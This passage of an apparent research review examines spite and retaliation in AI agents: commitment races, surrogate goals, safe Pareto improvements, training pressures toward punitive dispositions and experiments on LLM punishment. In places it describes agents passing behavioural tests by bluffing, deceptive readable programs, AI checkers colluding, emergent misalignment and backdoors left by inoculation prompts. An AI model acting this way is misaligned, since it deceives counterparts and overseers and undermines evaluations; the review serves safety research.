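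A taste for retaliation, however, keeps only the agent itself from abandoning the threat. An AI system's owner need not share the taste and may be able to switch it off. With a v of 2, retaliating takes 2 from the owner's payoff, so the owner has four times as much reason to intervene as it would with the fixed penalty. There are also ways to stop a program from rewriting itself without making it want anything. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed transactions automatically. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that an AI could hand a negotiation to a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit. If such a mechanism works, there is little reason to give the AI a taste for retaliation, but a taste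 may be the better safeguard if the AI can get around the mechanism.

### Threats that inspection weakens

A target that can read a threat can respond by visibly committing to ignore it. Suppose that Self cannot opt out, and that its program inflicts harm of 1.01 on defectors. An Other whose program always defects gets 0.99, slightly less than it would get by cooperating, so Other does better not to ignore the threat. Now suppose that Self's designer adds a sensible-looking exception for those whom punishment could never have deterred. Other can then write a program that always defects, qualify for the exception and collect 2. The exception rewards others for becoming undeterrable, but without it Self will sometimes punish people when punishment can do no good.

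Inspection can also reveal how to disarm the threatener. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1, that country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and that each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong country 2 then accepts nothing below 0.6, while a weak one accepts as little as 0.2.

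An offer of 0.6 always secures peace and leaves country 1 with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 leaves country 1 with 0.8 if country 2 is weak, but leads to war if country 2 is strong, and war is worth 0.2 to country 1. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer if it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two thirds. A strong country 2 then has to fight a war that inspectors could have prevented by confirming its strength.

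Country 2 has a strong army and would like to prove it, but it also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess the army will learn which. Country 1 would not risk a sneak attack on a guess, but it would attack if it knew. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. An AI system that opens its code to show that it will retaliate has the same problem if the code also reveals how to stop it.

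DiGiovanni and Clifton address this by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that reveals its private information only if the other side's device has committed that side to the agreed outcome. Otherwise the device reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove a version of Tennenholtz's theorem showing that such devices can sustain every efficient outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as under punishment. They also show how to build approximate versions from programs that simulate each other, and how to keep the simulations from running forever when there are more than two players. The punishment for refusing to disclose is again built into the device, so it doesn't depend on resentment. They add that current systems do not have these abilities.

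A more mundane obstacle affects both tastes and rules. Macé and colleagues expect other agents to under-react to changes in how spiteful an AI system is, because they may not know what shaped its preferences or may have made their own commitments before they found out. If nobody takes a system's taste for retaliation into account, the system bears the losses from retaliating without gaining any compliance.

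### Racing to commit first

Like updateless agents, agents that choose purely by consequences have a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that racing to do so could be dangerous for these agents. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to them. Among such agents, the first to commit gets its way, like Schelling's driver who speeds up until he cannot stop.

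An agent can commit "first" here without committing earlier in time. As each agent thinks, it gradually learns about the others and adapts to the commitments it has discovered so far. Thinking longer therefore risks discovering a commitment that the agent would then have to accommodate. Committing early avoids this risk, but the agent then commits when it knows least. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would be worse placed than people in this respect, because people can't take on a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI system could "just alter the code". He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she had been able to make any commitment stick.

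In his example of how a race could end badly, neither of the two AI systems is a bully. Each resolves to punish heavily anyone who bullies it, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

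Two agents' ideas of a fair split might clash. Suppose agent A can have up to 5 units of something without affecting agent B, who can then have 10. Each further unit for A takes 2 from B, so A can have 10 if B gets nothing. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If A believes in the second and B in the first, A sees B's demand for 10 as bullying, and B sees A's demand for 6.7 the same way. When they meet years later, they discover the disagreement and go to war. Neither has to be vengeful, and each could have resolved to resist bullying for purely defensive reasons. Kokotajlo says he is not certain how large the problem is.

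AI systems that can read each other's code may still collide in this way if they read it too late. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time to verify what the other side has locked in, both may commit to 60% before either learns of the other's demand.

Collisions can occur even when each program can read the other's full code without delay. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants that have to arrange a meeting for their principals. Both principals get 0 unless the assistants pick the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. An assistant can submit a stubborn program that always picks its principal's favourite slot, or a flexible one that gives way only to a stubborn program. If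 these are the only options, an assistant expects to do better with the stubborn program whenever it thinks the chance that the other is flexible is above one quarter. When both think so, both submit stubborn programs, which ignore each other's code and pick different slots, so there is no meeting.

### Making failed threats less harmful

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve this by adding a renegotiation step. A renegotiating program checks whether the other program also renegotiates and works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they play that instead. The two stubborn assistants would move to slot 3, and each principal would get 1. Under some assumptions about what players expect of each other, no player does worse by being willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff it could get in any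 efficient outcome, which here is also 1.

One of these assumptions is that the other side will not punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's later agenda lists others that may be fragile. The proofs assume that agents commit independently, so they don't yet cover commitment races. They also assume that each side can verify what the other's program would have done in circumstances that never arose. Without that ability, an agent that offers a milder outcome if bargaining fails may reasonably fear that the offer will lead others to demand more.

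Renegotiation is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, however they would have bargained otherwise. The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which examines whether people who send representatives to play a game for them could do better by agreeing to change the representatives' instructions, including what the representatives value. The method might work for agents like Kokotajlo's two enemies of bullying because the people don't have to agree on what would be fair.

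Changing what a representative values can redirect threats toward something harmless. In the earlier example, Alice can spend $500 to wipe out Bob's $10,000, and demands $1,000 not to. Suppose an AI agent bargains for Bob and pays 80% of the time. Alice gains $700 on average, and Bob loses $2,800, mostly from the times his agent refuses and she carries out the threat. Bob then gives his agent a surrogate goal, which is to mind Alice burning $500 of her own money exactly as much as it minds Bob losing his $10,000. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still pays 80% of the time and she still gains $700 on average, but Bob loses nothing when it refuses, so his average loss falls to $800.

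Alice has no objection because Bob has not become any harder to extort. But since nothing bad happens to Bob when his agent refuses, he is now tempted to have it refuse every time, and if Alice suspects this she will go back to threatening the $10,000. The surrogate goal therefore has to be credible, as Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The agent has to have an odd, useless concern, and Alice has to be able to tell that it does. Like a taste for revenge, a surrogate goal is a preference that an agent would have no reason to hold except for its effect on others.

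The two preferences work against each other, however. The scheme relies on Alice not caring whether she destroys Bob's money or her own, as long as it costs her the same. An extortionist who sees Bob's refusal as an insult does care, because burning her own money gives her no revenge. DiGiovanni's other main example, simulated conflict, has the same limitation. If bargaining fails, the two sides simulate a war and honour its result. In the example above, this would give the strong country 2 a 70% chance of the territory without fighting, which raises its expected payoff from 0.6 in a real war to 0.7, and country 1's from 0.2 to 0.3. But an agent that values a loss to its rival as much as an equal gain for itself gains nothing by avoiding the war, because the 0.1 it saves is offset by the 0.1 its rival saves. A more spiteful agent would prefer to fight. An agent that punishes only to deter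 can accept any substitute for real punishment that deters equally well.

Other ways to limit harm may require less inspection. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game, including disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Disarmament might appeal even to an avenger's owner. In the trust game, if the avenger with v = 2 gave up the means to inflict more than 1.1 in harm, it would still deter Other, but each accident would reduce Self's payoff by 0.55 instead of 2.

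Oesterheld and colleagues have tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate one. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn some of its own money. The aim was for a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had given in to the first. The researchers tried three main methods:

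- They explained the surrogate goal in the prompt.
- They fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further, on examples of the desired responses.
- They split the job into three separate steps, in which a model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and then responded to the translation without being told about surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning matched the models' ordinary responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When someone burned money for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models were of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so these figures are weak evidence of how well newer systems would do. The researchers measured what the models did, but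 not whether an outsider like Alice could verify it. The three-step method has an untested advantage there, because its steps are in ordinary code that Alice could read, whereas the effects of fine-tuning are spread through the model's weights.

### What others can verify about a model's disposition

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) had language models submit programs that other models could read, in place of moves, both in pairs and in evolving populations. It tested how well leading models could predict and classify such programs, and examined the programs they wrote. Some were cooperative, some simply maximised their own payoff, and others were deceptive. Readable code therefore does not guarantee an honest threat, because a program can be written to mislead its reader. The reader's safety depends on how well it understands the code.

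Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency, in which each program receives a belief about which program it faces instead of the other's code. When they simulated prisoner's dilemmas between formal programs, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged when higher-earning programs spread. They regard this as a risk because developers sometimes use AI systems to check one another's work, and there cooperation between the systems means collusion. In that setting, a program that defects on anyone who defects would punish a system for reporting its partner.

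Most agents at present would also have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to question a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know only its developer or model family. Two copies of the same model could come closest to Tennenholtz's matching programs, if each could confirm that the other was a copy. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and what it has read so far, so copies with different prompts may act differently.

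Behavioural tests can still be useful. Suppose Other arranges 20 trial defections and Self punishes all of them. Other can then be 95% confident that Self punishes at least 86% of the time in similar situations. At that rate, a penalty of 1.17 is enough to deter, not much more than the 1.01 needed under perfect inspection. Tests for the absence of a disposition are weaker. A model that punishes nobody in 20 trials could still punish up to 14% of the time, and a counterpart worried about a rare but extreme reaction would need far more trials.

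In principle, tests can also separate a taste from a simple rule. One test is to vary the cost of punishing. An avenger with v = 2 inflicts harm of 4 when each unit costs it 0.5, harm of 8 when a unit costs 0.25, and harm of 2 when it costs 1. A program with a fixed penalty inflicts the same harm each time, but a rule that scaled the penalty with cost would look like a taste. Another test is to offer the agent a harmless substitute that deters equally well and see whether it still chooses to inflict harm. Macé and colleagues suggest using alignment techniques to question a system about the reasoning behind its punishments, as one way to develop better tests.

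Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, could in theory answer the question more directly. Researchers would look for whether the network represents how far other agents are getting what they want, and whether it acts to reduce that. Macé and colleagues said they would consider such tools for studying spite if suitable ones became available. Deterrence would require the tools to do even more, since Other has to know what Self would do after a defection that has not happened. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda still lists verifying such hypothetical behaviour as an open problem.

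DiGiovanni's group is focusing on behaviour for now. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test how models reason about commitments, for example whether they recommend irreversible ones without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni notes that current models have mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and that it's unclear how well evidence from these models will apply to later systems.

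All such tests work only if the agent treats a real defection like a trial one. A bluffer that can tell them apart could pass the test by punishing all 20 trial defections, win Other's cooperation, and then leave a real defection unpunished to avoid losing the 0.5.

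## How training and competition could select for punitive AI agents

An AI system could come to want revenge without anyone deciding that it should. Developers adjust a neural network over many rounds toward whatever scores well, and a wish to see others lose might score well or develop alongside something that does. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could happen: spite might work as a commitment device, serve as a proxy for reward, be learned by imitating people, or arise when a system generalises badly from its training. They focus mainly on systems that developers have failed to give the intended goals, because even then it may matter a great deal whether a system is indifferent to others or wants to harm them.

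### Four routes to spite

Suppose a developer trains a population of agents on the trust game. The agents can look up one another's past behavior, and the developer periodically copies those with the highest average payoffs and deletes the rest. A selfish Self opts out and gets 0. An avenger with v = 0.75, whose record shows that it punishes defectors, averages about 0.86 even if Other defects by accident 5% of the time. The developer copies the avenger, perhaps without learning why it did well. Macé and colleagues take this commitment route from the indirect evolutionary models. The trained agent's preferences correspond to subjective utility, and its training score corresponds to fitness.

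An agent can also earn reward by harming others directly. Suppose two agents trade in a simulated market and the developer keeps whichever finishes ahead. If the first has 10 units and the second has 11, the first can spend 1 to destroy 3 of the second's and win by 9 to 8. This works even if nobody knows about the first agent's disposition or reacts to it.

Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, reward the same thing, and developers already train language models on them. *SPIRAL* (2025) introduced a method in which a model improves its reasoning by playing zero-sum text games against itself. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 29 families of games, 26 of them written by a language model. Some are negotiations over resources in which neither side knows what the resources are worth to the other. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw,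 so even a deal that benefits both sides counts as a win for at most one.

In such a game, wanting to win and wanting the other side to lose lead to the same moves, so both earn the same reward. The model may have learned neither desire, and may simply play to win when a prompt describes a game. Li and colleagues tested their model on mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, and those tests would not show which desire, if either, it had learned.

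Models that learn from people may learn to be vengeful. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what second players did in the $20 game at Virginia Tech. Those players punished most grabs when punishing was cheap and hardly any when it was expensive. An accurate model has to reproduce this pattern, and one compact way to do so is to want the grabber to suffer, but only if the price is low enough. Macé and colleagues point to other human habits that could have a similar effect. For example, negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, and some belief systems condemn sinners to eternal torment.

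Spite could also come from training that has nothing to do with conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, a catalogue of the group's work, describes an experiment in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated questions and claimed that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, as many as half of the responses were misaligned. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 only on expressions of unpopular tastes, in areas such as music and architecture, made 15.9% of its answers misaligned.

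Neither experiment was about retaliation, but an explanation in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* would also apply to it. According to the agenda, a model learns bundles of traits that tend to occur together in human writing, and training that strengthens one trait can bring out the others. A model might then become vengeful because its training rewarded something else that vengeful characters do. The agenda cites Bing Chat, which briefly tended to threaten its users, as an example of a puzzling personality. The center has moved from measuring traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness to studying how they emerge and how to steer them.

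These traits may not always occur together, however. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, amplified internal features of Llama-3.3-70B linked to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model became more exploitative, aggressive and callous by over ten standard deviations, while its ability to understand other people's feelings remained intact. The model already had these features, so the experiment shows that ordinary training leaves them in place, but not that further training would strengthen them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, some of which developers do not seem to have trained on purpose. These findings are not direct evidence of vengefulness, but they make an unintended taste for it more plausible.

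### Penalties that training never triggers

Macé and colleagues suspect that human vengeance evolved as a deterrent and then generalised badly, which would explain why it is often disproportionate. Training could produce the same excess in AI agents. If every agent expects a terrible penalty for breaking an agreement, nobody breaks it, so training never tests the penalty and its size never affects anyone's score.

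In the trust game with c at 0.5, Self loses about 0.5 each time it imposes a penalty of 1.01, and 50 each time it imposes a penalty of 100. If Other never defects, both versions of Self score 1 in every game. If Other defects by accident once in 1,000 games, the harsher version scores about 0.05 less per game, and training can correct the harshness. If accidents happen once in a million games, a training run of 10,000 games has about a 1% chance of including one. At that rate, an agent that keeps the penalty of 100 and plays ten million games after its release will inflict it about ten times.

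A program with a fixed rule could have this flaw without any taste for revenge. But Macé and colleagues think training may also favour a taste for revenge, because a general wish to punish could be simpler for a network to learn than how to work out which punishments are useful. Agents of both kinds score the same as long as nothing triggers the penalty.

### Where selection could act

Training is only one of the processes that determine which AI agents become common. Developers choose which models to release, users choose agents to act for them, and companies copy agents that do well. These processes differ in whether the parties an agent deals with can see its disposition, whether those parties adapt to it, and whether success depends on doing better than others.

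| Where selection acts | Can counterparts see the disposition? | Do they adapt to it? | Is success relative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in multi-agent training | Through past play, or through code if agents can read it | Yes, if they learn during the same training | Always in zero-sum games; otherwise it depends on the scoring |
| A developer's choice among candidate models | Seldom, in short tests | Seldom | Yes, but harming rivals helps only if the candidates meet |
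| Users' choice of a bargaining agent | Through the model's reputation, but not its private instructions | Yes, over time | Mostly absolute |
| Copying among deployed agents | Through reputation or inspection | Yes | Relative where agents compete for the same customers |

Training can favour a punitive disposition as a commitment device only if counterparts see the disposition and adapt to it. If agents are selected for relative success, spite can be advantageous even when counterparts do neither. Imitation and bad generalisation don't depend on visibility, adaptation or selection for relative success, so they could produce spite even in a model that trains alone.

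Self-play could select against punishment, even though it seems to meet the conditions for the commitment route because the opponent is a copy that changes along with the model. Li and colleagues' training update treats one side as the learner and the other as part of its environment. If a model were trained this way on the trust game, punishing a defection would reduce Self's payoff and would be the last move in the game, so each update would make punishment rarer. Any deterrence would raise payoffs only in later games, and the update would reinforce Self's moves in those games instead of the earlier punishment.

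Training can favor a punitive disposition for its value as a commitment if the developer compares whole agents over many games, as in the population described earlier, or if each game lasts long enough for deterrence to benefit the agent within it. But in long games, punishing only as a means to an end can earn as much reward as a taste for revenge, so training could produce either. Macé and colleagues expect networks to learn motives about other agents' preferences more readily when those preferences are easy to observe. Spite is one such motive, so training agents to read one another's code could make it more likely.

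Picking the best of several candidate models always involves comparing them, but spite helps a candidate only when the developer tests the candidates against each other. If the two traders in the earlier example had worked in separate copies of the market, the first would have spent 1 to hurt a stranger whose score did not count in the comparison. Its score would have fallen from 10 to 9, while its rival scored 11.

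### Choosing an agent to bargain for you

People who let an AI agent bargain for them can choose what it will try to achieve. Economists have studied the same choice, under the name strategic delegation, with owners who hire managers. An owner who wants only profit can earn more by hiring a manager who also values sales. In the earlier example, two firms face a price of 12 minus their combined output, and each earns 16 if both owners pursue profit. If one owner instead hires a manager who cares about profit plus a bonus of 3 per unit sold, the manager produces 6, and the rival, knowing this, cuts its output to 3. The price falls to 3, and the owner's firm earns 18 before the manager's pay, while the rival earns 9.

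Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that when both owners can do this and their firms compete on quantity, each owner rewards its manager for extra output by more than that output adds to profit. In the example, both owners settle on a bonus of 2.4 per unit, each firm produces 4.8, and each earns 11.52, well below the 16 it would have earned without managers. An owner who went back to rewarding only profit while the other kept its bonus would earn just 10.24. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, owners instead reward extra output by less than it adds to profit. Like selection, delegation therefore favours aggressive agents only in some kinds of competition.

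Mutual delegation does not always leave both owners worse off. *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 1997) models agents who receive a payment per unit and bear the production costs, so each agent's output does not depend on what the other firm does. An owner who delegates alone gains an advantage, but when both delegate, their contracts cancel out and the firms earn the ordinary profit. Selection on preferences in the same market makes the firms more competitive, raising their output by up to 20%. The published version, *Indirect evolution vs. strategic delegation* (1999), investigates when the two approaches lead to similar outcomes. AI agents that read and respond to each other seem closer to Fershtman and Judd's managers than to agents whose output does not depend on their rivals'.

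Dufwenberg and Güth also found that the advantage disappears if rivals cannot see the contract. The owner then does best with an agent that only maximises profit. An AI agent's counterpart may know which model it faces but not the user's instructions. A user could therefore gain from a model with a public reputation for retaliating, but not from secretly telling a mild model to retaliate.

Users may also be reluctant to hand over the decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on bargaining among several parties, users accepted the extra mental effort of working with an AI adviser to keep a sense of control. They may also have preferred an adviser because the instructions did not tell them how well the AI performed. A user who keeps the final say also decides, after a defection, whether punishing is worth the loss, so the adviser's threats are no more credible than the user's own.

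The evidence on what people want from their agents is mixed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed, but that several other studies found delegation led to more selfish behaviour and cheating. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites work by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially with the person delegating. A vengeful user might therefore get a vengeful agent whatever the model's default. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also notes that firms can use agents to negotiate with suppliers they could not afford to deal with individually. The gains and mistakes of a single disposition would then be repeated across many contracts.

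### Copying among deployed agents

A company that sees a rival's negotiating agent doing well can adopt the same model and similar instructions. It then copies the whole disposition, including parts that had nothing to do with the agent's success, such as a penalty that nobody has yet triggered.

Copies of a model also share a reputation. If counterparts recognise the model but cannot see how each owner has set it up, one copy's retaliation makes them more careful with all the others. That copy's owner bears the loss from punishing, but every owner shares the benefit, so an owner can gain by secretly turning off its copy's retaliation. Companies that imitate the more profitable set-up will do the same until counterparts notice and start to defect, much as people who only pretend to be vengeful undermine those who are. If counterparts could inspect each copy's settings, owners who kept retaliation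 on would also keep its benefit.

Competition can favour punitive policies even among agents that care only about their own profit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites evidence that pricing algorithms in the German petrol market adapted their strategies to collude, and research in which independent learning algorithms learned to collude in simple settings. Collusion normally lasts only if a firm that cuts its price expects its rivals to retaliate. So a firm that adopts such an algorithm may acquire a punitive disposition along with higher profits.

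### Changes to training

Macé and colleagues propose several ways to reduce these pressures. One is to select among interacting candidate models on absolute performance, so that an agent gains nothing by lowering others' scores. But if a developer picks the highest scorer from a group that played together, the candidates are still competing with one another. Testing each candidate separately against the same fixed set of partners would avoid this.

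Macé and colleagues also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others. In a strictly zero-sum game, this doesn't change the best moves. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each player also receives a quarter of the other's reward, a win becomes worth 0.75 and a loss −0.75. Developers would have to replace such games, and Macé and colleagues recommend tasks that build the same abilities without rewarding spite. They make an exception for safety methods that depend on a contest, such as Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. They would also remove games like Chicken, where committing to aggression makes the other side back down.

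Li and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much developers would lose by giving up zero-sum games. Their small model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5% before training to 62.5% after learning from a larger model's play, and to 64.9% after playing against itself. The same amount of ordinary reasoning material from the larger model raised it to 60.8%, so most of the improvement did not depend on zero-sum games. The remaining 2 to 4 points could still matter to a developer in a close race, and Li and colleagues found that the benefit grew with the number of game families. Developers might only need to change how the negotiation games are scored, so that each side's score is the value of what it obtains.

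For training by imitation, Macé and colleagues propose filtering the data and telling human demonstrators how to behave in dealings with others. Removing every punishment from the records of the $20 game would teach the model to accept any grab, so it would deter nobody. But the records seldom show whether someone punished out of anger or to deter, which makes it hard to remove only the angry punishments. Instructing demonstrators in advance avoids this problem because the developer can specify the reason for punishing.

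To find penalties that training never triggers, developers could search for inputs that provoke conflict and train against spiteful responses. They could also make Other defect on purpose in some games. But a training method that credits each action only with what follows it would then remove the whole penalty, including the part that deters defection. Macé and colleagues say that training an updateless punishment policy might be desirable in principle, but doubt that it would be easy in practice.

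Another technique, inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk helped develop, changes how a model generalises by adding an instruction to the training data that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait. The model then shows much less of the trait when the instruction is absent. A developer might begin every zero-sum training game with an instruction to want the opponent to lose. A later paper found that using one such prompt throughout training leaves a backdoor, so similar prompts still bring out the trait. Training on clearly harmless examples under various other prompts reduced this effect to the level of a model trained on clean data.

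All of these measures assume that training can influence what a system ends up wanting even if its developers lose control of its other goals. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. If a system's final goals depend heavily on the order of its training, developers have to predict which motives a given set-up will produce and how they will become lasting goals. If the order matters little, changing what training rewards could still help, provided that networks do not tend to learn to fake good behaviour during training.

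*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested how well preferences from character training, which gives a model a chosen personality, survive later reinforcement learning. After further training that put no pressure on them, a preference about cheese remained at 90.0% to 99.7%, while a pro-American one ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. An early aversion to spite could likewise persist or weaken. Rewards that opposed the trained character also made harmful actions more common, which suggests that competitive games late in training could undo earlier character training.

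### Whether a less spiteful AI gets worse deals

Removing spite from an AI system could also backfire. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that competitors may offer worse deals to a system they see as less spiteful, and that this matters most if the system shares human values and its competitors do not.

If the two countries on the verge of war fight, the strong country 2 can expect 0.6 and country 1 can expect 0.2, so both prefer any split that gives country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose they would settle in the middle, at 0.7. If country 2 uses an AI system so spiteful that it counts each unit country 1 gets as a loss of 2, the system would rather fight than accept less than about 0.73. If country 1 knows this, the middle of the range moves to about 0.77, and country 2 gains almost 0.07. If country 1 doesn't know and offers 0.7, the AI refuses, the countries fight, and each gets 0.1 less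 than it would have without the spite.

In this example, spite is advantageous only if country 1 recognises it and adjusts its offer more than 60% of the time. Macé and colleagues reply that other agents will under-react to spite because of ignorance or earlier commitments, so they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

Verifiable transparency removes the ignorance, so country 1 in the example would always adjust its offer. Removing country 2's spite would then lower its payoff by almost 0.07 every time.

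Prior commitments may still hold under transparency. Country 1 could commit to offering 0.7 regardless of the other side's disposition, much like Parfit's threat-ignorer. If country 2 could see this before choosing its AI system, it would do better to choose one without spite. But country 2 could commit first by visibly installing a spiteful system that it cannot replace, and country 1 would then do better to raise its offer. How much counterparts react would depend on who commits before learning what the other has done, so transparency considerably weakens the reply.

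Macé and colleagues add that preventing spite probably makes the most difference when alignment fails, in which case the system that gets worse deals would be misaligned. This answers the objection for that case, but developers have to choose their training methods before they know whether alignment will succeed.

Transparency also makes spite easier to replace. If counterparts can read a system's rule for imposing penalties, the rule can deter them even if the system has no wish to harm them. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends safe Pareto improvements partly because they can make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power. The objection is therefore most serious when counterparts can tell from a system's reputation that it is spiteful but cannot verify a rule that could replace the spite.

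## How present AI agents punish in experiments

Language models give up some of their own payoff to punish others in many experimental games, but most of these games leave the reason unclear. Even without wanting the wrongdoer to suffer, a model might punish to change what happens in later rounds, to look good to an onlooker, or because its prompt describes someone who punishes.

Experimenters can remove the instrumental reasons for punishing by letting agents punish secretly in the last round of a game, where punishment cannot build a reputation or improve later rounds. If punishing also lowers the agent's total payoff, an instrumental punisher has no reason to do it, but Friedman and Singh's avenger and an agent with a fixed rule will still punish. As in the earlier examples, increasing the payoff lost by punishing should make an avenger punish less but should not affect an agent with a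 fixed rule. Experimenters can also vary the offence. An avenger whose anger depends on the severity of the offence inflicts more harm as the offence gets worse, while an agent with a rule such as "punish any unfair split" responds the same way each time.

Harm counts as punishment only if it responds to a wrong. In *The Pain Axis*, a 2026 study of language models, researchers amplified an internal direction linked to pain. The larger models then chose harmful options that gained them nothing, and even chose to delete their own weights. Nobody had wronged the models, so these choices were not punishment. The researchers attribute them mostly to a weaker tendency to avoid harm.

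A model does not keep the points it wins in these experiments, so giving them up to punish is a sacrifice only to the extent that the model is actually trying to earn them.

### Punishing a stranger's unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) came close to meeting all these conditions. In its game, one player divides 30 points with another while the model watches. The model has 10 points of its own and can give up some of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The number required varies from 0 to 9. The players are anonymous and a new pair appears in each of the 60 rounds, so punishing cannot improve how anyone treats the model later.

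The researchers compared 1,017 people with 1,017 agents on each of four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped when the divider kept 16 points instead of 15, then stayed about as high up to a division of 20 to 10. The models were also less sensitive to price, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose.

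A wish for equal outcomes cannot explain this. Punishing someone who kept 16 points leaves the players with 0 and 14, so the gap between them grows from 2 points to 14. The models were behaving punitively, but their punishment varied little with its price or the severity of the offence, which suggests they were following a rule more than acting on a taste for punishment. Liu and colleagues also think the models may fall back on a learned rule, but they argue that something like emotion drives the choice too. Asking an agent to rate its feelings made it punish more, and all the models except GPT-3.5 gave more positive ratings after punishing than after letting the division stand.

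That evidence is weaker than it looks, because asking about feelings straight after an unfair division may prompt the model to continue as an indignant person would. It has learned from human writing, in which indignant people punish. The rating could then change the model's choice even if the model has no wish to see the divider lose. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were more sensitive to price than the other two, but less sensitive than people.

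*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) compared public with private punishment. Each GPT-4o agent watched a player keep all of $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Of the agents, 64.8% punished when their next partner would learn of the decision, compared with 48.9% when it stayed private.

Agents that punished in public received more money from their next partner but did not keep more money on average. The partner decided how much to send, the experimenter tripled it, and the agent chose how much to return. Partners sent about 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to others. If partners started with $10, a punisher received about $2.70 more, so a selfish agent could have spent $2 on punishing to build a reputation, kept the whole transfer and come out ahead. But punishers returned a larger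 share than the others did. Both groups kept about $6.75 on average, so punishers did not recover the $2 they had spent on punishing.

About three quarters of the punishment survived in private, where it could not bring any of these benefits. Cross and colleagues treat their agents as stand-ins for people and take this private punishment as a sign of an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness. It is weaker evidence about the model itself. Before deciding, each agent described its own approach to fairness and profit based on an assigned personality, so the 48.9% may mainly reflect the mix of personalities. Every agent without an assigned personality punished, but Cross and colleagues ran the private condition only on agents with personalities, so it is unclear whether plain GPT-4o would also pay to punish in secret.

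### Unfair offers and broken cooperation

Rejecting a low offer in a one-round ultimatum game is also costly punishment. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models rejected low offers, as people do, unless the researchers told them to act as purely rational maximisers. The results varied with the model and the prompt. If an owner can stop a model from rejecting low offers with one sentence, the other side has little reason to fear rejection.

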